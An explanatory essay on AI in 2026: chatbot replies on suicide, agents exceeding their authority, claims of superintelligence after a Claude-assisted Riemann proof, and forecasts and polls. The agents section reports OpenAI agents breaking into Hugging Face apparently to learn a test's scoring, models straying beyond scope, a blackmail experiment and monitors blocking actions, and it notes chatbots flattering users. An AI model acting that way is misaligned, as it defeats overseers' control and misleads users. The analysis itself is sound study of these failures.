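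OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. It had consulted more than 170 clinicians about how the model should respond. Because OpenAI chose hard cases, the remaining 9% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use. The clinicians who judged the replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts differ about what a good reply is.

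OpenAI had also acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, where the heaviest users presumably spend much of their time.

Chatbots in use have flattered people who needed to hear an objection. This is compatible with the models' high scores on emotional-intelligence tests, because a model can identify what psychologists recommend and still not do it. None of this evidence compares chatbots with human helpers talking to the same people, so it can't show which has better emotional judgement.

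### Agents that exceeded their authority

During 2026, several AI agents acted beyond what their developers had authorised. In the most serious known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after discovering the break-in. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models and promised to publish such reports regularly. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

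It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. At Anthropic, a monitor checks every action by agents on the company's main internal platform before it happens. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. Some of the blocked actions may have been harmless, and the monitor may have missed harmful ones. No comparable figure exists for human employees.

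These incidents could mean that the agents had poor judgement, or that they competently pursued the wrong goal. In the first case, an agent might fail to notice that a step went beyond what its owner wanted, much as a new employee might borrow a colleague's password because it was on a note beside the screen. In the second, an agent rewarded in training for finishing tasks might recognise the limit and cross it because doing so helped to finish the task.

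The two explanations predict different behaviour. An agent with poor judgement would probably exceed its limits haphazardly, even where it gains nothing, and improve a good deal once somebody spelled them out. An agent with the wrong goal would probably exceed them mainly where this helps with the task, and answer correctly if asked whether a step is allowed.

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study seem to have shown poor judgement. They ignored explicit rules about the length of the paper and how long to spend on exploration, which only made their papers worse. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their results, although more impressive results would have helped the agents. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

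The Hugging Face incident fits the other explanation better. METR investigated it and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. That would make sense for a system whose goal was a high score, and the break-in took considerable skill. In Anthropic's earlier blackmail experiment, some models acknowledged that what they were about to do was unethical.

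But the two explanations can be hard to separate. An agent may understand a rule at the start of a task and fail to apply it several hundred steps later, when the instruction is a tiny part of the text in its context window. To an observer, this could look like deliberate disobedience. People may also have set the limit so vaguely that a sensible employee would have misread it. The public reports about GPT-6.1 Astra don't give enough detail to tell which explanation applies.

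An agent that can't recognise the limits of its authority lacks an ability that many jobs require, so its poor judgement would count against calling it superintelligent. Competently pursuing the wrong goal would not count against it, because a superintelligence could have almost any goal. A company has good reason to withhold authority from the agent in both cases, but the remedies would differ. Clearer instructions and better training in recognising limits might correct poor judgement, whereas an agent with the wrong goal might use the same training to work out which limits its developers enforce.

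Under either explanation, good written advice is a poor guide to how an agent will behave. Readers had rated GPT-4o's moral advice highly, yet far more capable models exceeded their authority, even though any of them could probably have condemned that behavior in writing.

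## Claims that superintelligence has arrived, and surveys of opinion

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Two days later, Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived, and Yann LeCun asked why, in that case, no car could drive itself everywhere. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote the same day that superintelligence was "arriving".

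### What Alpöge and Claude proved

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for any number s above 1 is the sum 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s and so on. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is exactly 1/2.

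These zeros determine how much the number of primes can differ from a smooth estimate. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the usual estimate is about 78,628, an error of 130. If the hypothesis is true, this error can't exceed about 550 (√x × ln x ÷ 8π, where x is one million), and the same formula limits the error for every larger x. As recently as August, Anthropic had written that nobody had proved or disproved the hypothesis. Mathematicians had shown only that at least 41.6% of the zeros are where Riemann said.

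Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, rather than an ordinary paper. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, uses logical axioms to confirm that the argument has no gaps.

The next day, people who develop and use Lean certified the proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

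1. The statement of the hypothesis is the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had already examined.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

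Comparing the statements matters because the kernel would also accept a flawless proof of a slightly different theorem. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard raised this concern on the day of the announcement, when he was already 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof was right, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

The original Riemann hypothesis is therefore about as certain as a new theorem can be. Alpöge also claims to have proved the generalised hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions, but the joint statement certifies only the proof of the original hypothesis.

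Many news reports give a different impression. On 23 November, Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, described the proof as still under mathematical scrutiny, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* called the claim unverified. As late as December, The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* was writing about what would happen once somebody had verified it. (Some reports also repeated that the work filled 250,000 pages. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that Alpöge apologised for a joke about that figure.)

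Part of the confusion is that "verified" can mean either that a computer has checked every step of a proof or that a person has understood the whole argument. So far, only the first is true of this proof. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* that the computer check made it very likely the proof would satisfy him too, but that he still had to do the work. In early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) described the proof as "found and formally verified". The institute expected that people would find it hard to understand. It offers $1 million for a solution and hasn't decided whether to pay.

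### How much of the proof was Claude's

The Lean check shows that the proof is correct, but not how much Claude contributed to it. Most of the evidence on that comes from Alpöge, who wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". According to International Business Times, Alpöge said that he steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the two to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

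Anthropic hasn't given further details. It declined to comment to Bloomberg, according to Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, and didn't reply to the Associated Press. The model was an internal version of Claude, so outsiders can't test how far it gets on the same problem without Alpöge. A definition of superintelligence applies to a system, so if the proof needed one of the world's better number theorists to choose the direction, it is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone than the headlines suggest.

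An unaided person may have been able to do what Claude did. Within hours of the announcement, mathematicians learned of a 900-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the hypothesis for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considers the draft credible and free of major gaps, but other mathematicians have raised questions about it and Masullo says it isn't ready for submission. If the draft holds up, Claude would differ from the best human on this problem mainly in speed. The difference would still be very large, since Alpöge says his work with Claude took months.

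### Musk's claim and LeCun's reply

El Cronista (2026) reports that Musk was replying to Liv Boeree, a commentator who had joked that the location of a function's zeros now affected the value of a trillion-dollar company. Musk welcomed everyone to the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses people and technological change speeds up dramatically. He didn't say which model was superintelligent or offer any evidence beyond the proof they were discussing.

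He didn't define superintelligence either, but he apparently treats one extraordinary intellectual achievement as sufficient. Such an achievement doesn't meet a threshold definition, because number theory is only a small part of cognitive work.

LeCun replied that we supposedly have superintelligence but still don't have "level-5" self-driving cars, which need no human help on any road or in any conditions. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" (full post in NDTV, 2026). He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, whereas companies have billions of hours of training data, and that robots can't come close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

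LeCun's reply implies that a superintelligence must have the skills that ordinary people have and must learn them about as quickly. The objection about missing skills is weaker, because most definitions cover only cognitive tasks, which can exclude a robot's poor manual dexterity, and the phrase "nearly all" allows driving to be an exception. Slow learning is a more serious problem, because it would leave a system worse than people at unfamiliar jobs.

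One reader objected that the 17-year-old had in fact had 17 years of training. That is a fair point, but 17 years is only about 100,000 waking hours, and the teenager spent most of them doing other things. A billion hours of driving data is 10,000 times as much.

Another reader pointed out that driverless taxis already carry passengers and may drive better than people. Both claims can be true, since a taxi can be safer than a human driver on one city's streets but unable to handle a snowbound farm track. The two readers and LeCun largely agreed on what the cars can do.

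### Wang's argument

Wang made a more careful case than Musk. According to Raj, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The Riemann hypothesis may be the most intellectually demanding problem that people have ever devised, and a proof now exists that AI helped to produce.
2. Work in other fields, including AI research, is much less intellectually demanding.
3. So models are, or soon will be, intelligent enough for that work too. What they still lack is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".
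4. Those gaps are likely to close, and AI will then vastly outperform the best humans across nearly every field.

The word "plumbing" presumably means the connections between a model and the tools, data and permissions it needs to do a job.

Wang supports the argument with an earlier case. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 began scoring very highly on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for school students. Models were then poor at most office work, although the hardest AIME problems demand more raw reasoning than most office jobs. Over the next two years, models became far better at programming, hacking and long tasks. Wang takes this to mean that their reasoning developed before their practical skills.

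The second step is weak because it treats intellectual difficulty as a single scale with mathematics at the top. If ability isn't one quantity, a system can be superb at number theory and poor at something most people find easy. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a possible world in which AI models solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Software can often check the result in the fields where models improved most after 2024, as it can in mathematics, so those improvements are poor evidence about tasks such as planning a wedding.

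The gaps Wang lists are also larger than they look. A new hospital manager has to learn on the job which consultants answer emails, which suppliers deliver late, and what the staff will put up with. Wang doesn't count a lack of this domain-specific know-how as a lack of intelligence, but under a definition based on performance, a system without it would run the hospital badly and wouldn't qualify as superintelligent.

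### The verdicts of Bostrom, Marcus and Turner

Nick Bostrom judged in 2026 that current models fall short of superintelligence because they lack continual learning. His definition doesn't mention learning, but a model that can't retain what it learned on earlier jobs is unlikely to meet it. He and Wang seem to be describing much the same weakness, though Bostrom counts it against calling the systems superintelligent, while Wang regards it as one of the last practical obstacles.

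Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, complained that people who announce superintelligence don't define their terms. The complaint is clearly fair to Musk but less so to Wang, who writes about models that "greatly surpass humanity in every field". Wang doesn't say, though, how to measure this or whether a model would have to beat individuals or whole professions.

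Alex Turner, formerly a research scientist at Google DeepMind, told an NDTV conference in October, before the proof, that some models were already superhuman in specific fields but struggled with other tasks that people find fairly easy. He thought superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. The proof fits his description well, since it is an extreme example of superhuman ability in one field and doesn't show improvement on the tasks that models struggled with.

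| Speaker | What superintelligence requires | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | Not stated; one extraordinary achievement seems to be enough | It has arrived |
| LeCun | Ordinary human skills, learned about as quickly (implied) | It hasn't arrived |
| Wang | Greatly surpassing humanity in every field | It is arriving |
| Bostrom | Greatly exceeding people in virtually all domains of interest | Models lack continual learning |
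| Marcus | Asks the claimants for a definition | The claims are too vague |
| Turner | More than superhuman skill in some fields | Perhaps 12 to 18 months away |

### Disagreements about facts and about the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers suggested a way to tell whether a dispute is only about the meaning of a word. The parties stop using the word and see whether they still disagree about anything.

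Musk and LeCun's public quarrel is mostly about which facts the word "superintelligence" should depend on. If neither could use the word, Musk could still say that a model had helped to solve the hardest problem in mathematics. LeCun would presumably agree, and add that no car drives itself everywhere and no robot is as dexterous as a child. Musk might be more optimistic about how soon his company Tesla will change that, but he could hardly claim that it already has.

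Wang and LeCun would still disagree about the future. Wang expects know-how, integration work and experiments to close the remaining gaps. LeCun has argued for years that language models are the wrong kind of system for human-level intelligence, whatever is added to them. Evidence could settle this disagreement. If models that excel at mathematics learn to run a laboratory or a building site about as quickly as a capable newcomer, Wang will have been right. If they improve only where software can check their work, LeCun's position will look much stronger.

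How much Claude contributed to the proof is also a factual question, and Anthropic could largely answer it by publishing the transcripts.

A dispute about the meaning of "superintelligence" can still have practical consequences, particularly when Congress is considering a ban on whatever the word covers. More tests of Claude won't resolve the dispute, because people would have to agree on what they want the word for.

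### Interests and expertise

Everybody in this dispute has something to gain. Anthropic listed its shares the day before Alpöge's announcement, raising $81 billion. TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem* quotes him calling the timing "horrible" and the cynical explanation false. His motives hardly matter for judging the proof, because anyone with enough computing power can rerun the check, as Andrew Sutherland of MIT did on his own computer. His motives matter more for judging his account of Claude's contribution, which nobody outside the company can test.

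Musk owns an AI developer and sells cars with self-driving software. LeCun left Meta to found a company based on a different approach to AI, so doubts about language models help his business. Marcus has staked much of his reputation on the claim that language models are limited.

Wang was praising a competitor's achievement, which is some reason to take him seriously, but he also leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, and a belief that superintelligence is close helps to justify its enormous budget. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes a follow-up post in which he defended Meta's safety record. In his essay, Wang urges the industry to leave its "default path", but he doesn't say whether Meta is on it, as Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* notes.

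The mathematicians are very well placed to judge how hard the problem was. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, that he never expected to see even a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, proved in his lifetime. OpenAI announced a proof of that in October, and he found the proof of the full hypothesis several orders of magnitude more shocking. His surprise is good evidence of a leap in mathematics, but weak evidence about negotiation or nursing, where he has no special knowledge.

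### Whether sceptics keep moving the bar

People who think superintelligence is here, or close, often accuse sceptics of changing their standard. They say a sceptic will claim that a task requires real intelligence, then decide that it doesn't once a machine has done it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler made a version of this complaint when he described intelligence as "whatever machines haven't done yet". If sceptics change the standard after every success, no evidence could meet it.

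Chess is the usual example of a skill once thought to require general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might sometimes be too bored to play. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching around 200 million positions a second.

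Hofstadter's test turned out to be a bad one. It reasonably assumed that a machine would have to play chess the way people do, with abilities that are useful elsewhere, and Deep Blue showed that it didn't. People who dropped chess as a test after 1997 had learned something about chess and weren't necessarily making excuses.

Mathematics provides a more recent case. Before the Riemann proof, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Live Science that mathematics had not yet had an equivalent of Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov at chess, which would be a computer producing "a proof of a theorem that no human can prove". The Riemann proof comes very close to that. A sceptic could object that Alpöge steered the work or that Masullo may have managed without AI, and both objections follow from Buzzard's wording.

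A new complaint that proving theorems was never the important part would be much harder to defend. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng comes close to making it in The Week's summary of her article for *The Observer*. She compares the proof to flying a helicopter up Everest, a great achievement for helicopters that has nothing to do with mountaineering. This makes sense if the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, but it doesn't address the claim that AI can now out-prove mathematicians. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026), also a mathematician, expects people to remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in arguably the most difficult kind of mental work.

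A sceptic who gives up a test after a machine passes it should be able to explain how the machine passed without the ability the test was meant to measure. This was easy for Deep Blue because its engineers knew how it worked, but nobody yet has such an explanation for Claude. Mathematicians are still working out what ideas the proof uses, and Keating's first impression is that they are completely different from those in the quasi-Riemann proof.

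The charge of moving the bar doesn't fit LeCun well. His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, already used the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours, and his standard is the same now. The charge doesn't fit people who use Bostrom's definition either, since it has required superiority in virtually all domains since 2014. By that definition, the people who treated a single theorem as sufficient in November lowered the bar.

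Some of them can reply that they had named this theorem in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, wrote after the announcement that people had singled out the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI traces the hypothesis's reputation partly to Bostrom's 2014 book, which imagines an AI that turns the solar system into computing material to settle it. But Bostrom used the hypothesis to illustrate the danger of giving a superintelligence a badly chosen goal, and didn't propose it as a test. A result can also be a useful warning sign without proving that superintelligence has arrived.

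### Forecasts by researchers and forecasters

Surveys don't rely on a few famous people, but their results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. The research group AI Impacts ran the largest one in late 2023, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and Grace and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

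The survey randomly gave respondents one of two questions about the same broad possibility. One asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other asked the same about every *occupation*. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

This 69-year difference makes little logical sense, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The questions were assigned at random, so the gap can't be due to a difference between the two groups. Before answering, respondents who got the question about occupations had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Whatever the cause, many AI researchers evidently don't have a settled forecast for a survey to record.

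The dates were also unstable over time. A year earlier, the same questions had produced 2060 and 2164.

Respondents to the survey thought AI would take about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Clay institute's Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. It took about three years, if the result counts despite Alpöge's steering. Specialists didn't expect it so soon either. Terence Tao, one of the most distinguished living mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

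The Forecasting Research Institute had asked superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, whether anyone would solve another Millennium problem before the end of 2026. They gave it a 10% chance. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Several such surprises in the same direction would be stronger evidence that forecasters are underestimating progress.

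The institute's 2026 panel answered questions about AGI in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical results. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the institute's experts gave a median 80% chance that AGI will exist by 2100. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Combining the experts' figures gives a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), lower than the 50% a reader might infer from the median date alone.

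Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, are much earlier. In July 2026, its users expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI in October 2032. Metaculus defines both by checklists:

- The weakly general system has to pass a kind of Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American college-entrance exam, and explore the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after limited practice.
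- The general system faces a longer and harder Turing test and has to answer exam questions across many subjects and solve programming problems. It also has to assemble a complicated model car with a robot's hands.

| Survey | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |
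| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four fairly easy tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including the model car | October 2032 |

The Metaculus dates and the panel's dates are compatible, because a system could pass every test on Metaculus's harder list and still be worse than a good barrister, in which case it wouldn't meet the panel's definition. The headlines "experts expect AGI in 2050" and "forecasters expect AGI in 2032" may therefore reflect little disagreement about what AI will be able to do.

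None of these questions is about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The panel's standard comes closest because it covers so many occupations, but a system could meet it and still be worse than most of the top tenth of professionals in each one, which is well short of the "far exceeds" in Bostrom's definition.

The samples also have limits. Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and people with strong views may have been more willing to answer. Metaculus users choose which questions to forecast, and many of them follow AI closely. The respondents know a lot about AI or forecasting, but a prediction about every occupation also requires some knowledge of what people in other fields do, such as surgeons and barristers.

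### Polls of the public

Polls mostly ask the public what should happen with superintelligence, which people can answer without technical knowledge. In a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI, either permanently or until it was proven safe and controllable, and 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to artificial minds, found in 2023 that 63% of Americans supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

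The results are similar even though the questions offered different choices. But the 64% includes both people who would accept superhuman AI with proof of safety and people who never want it, and only the second group clearly supports a permanent ban. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition, so it had an interest in the result and its questions need careful reading. Still, the wording is less likely to have produced the majority because a separate survey found similar results.

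Respondents asked about "superhuman" AI or AI "smarter than humans" have to guess which tasks count and which humans the AI has to beat. One person may picture a program that beats everybody at chess, and another a machine that could run the world. The Future of Life Institute's petition is more exact, since it specifies all humans and essentially all cognitive tasks. A poll that used that definition might get different answers.

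Such polls can show that many people are worried and want governments to act, but not how capable AI is or when superintelligence will arrive. These views matter in a democracy even if respondents don't share a definition. The wording of polls has become more important since September 2026, when the White House told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". If a pollster asks about superintelligence without defining it, some respondents may think of a machine that surpasses humanity and others of ordinary software such as email filters.
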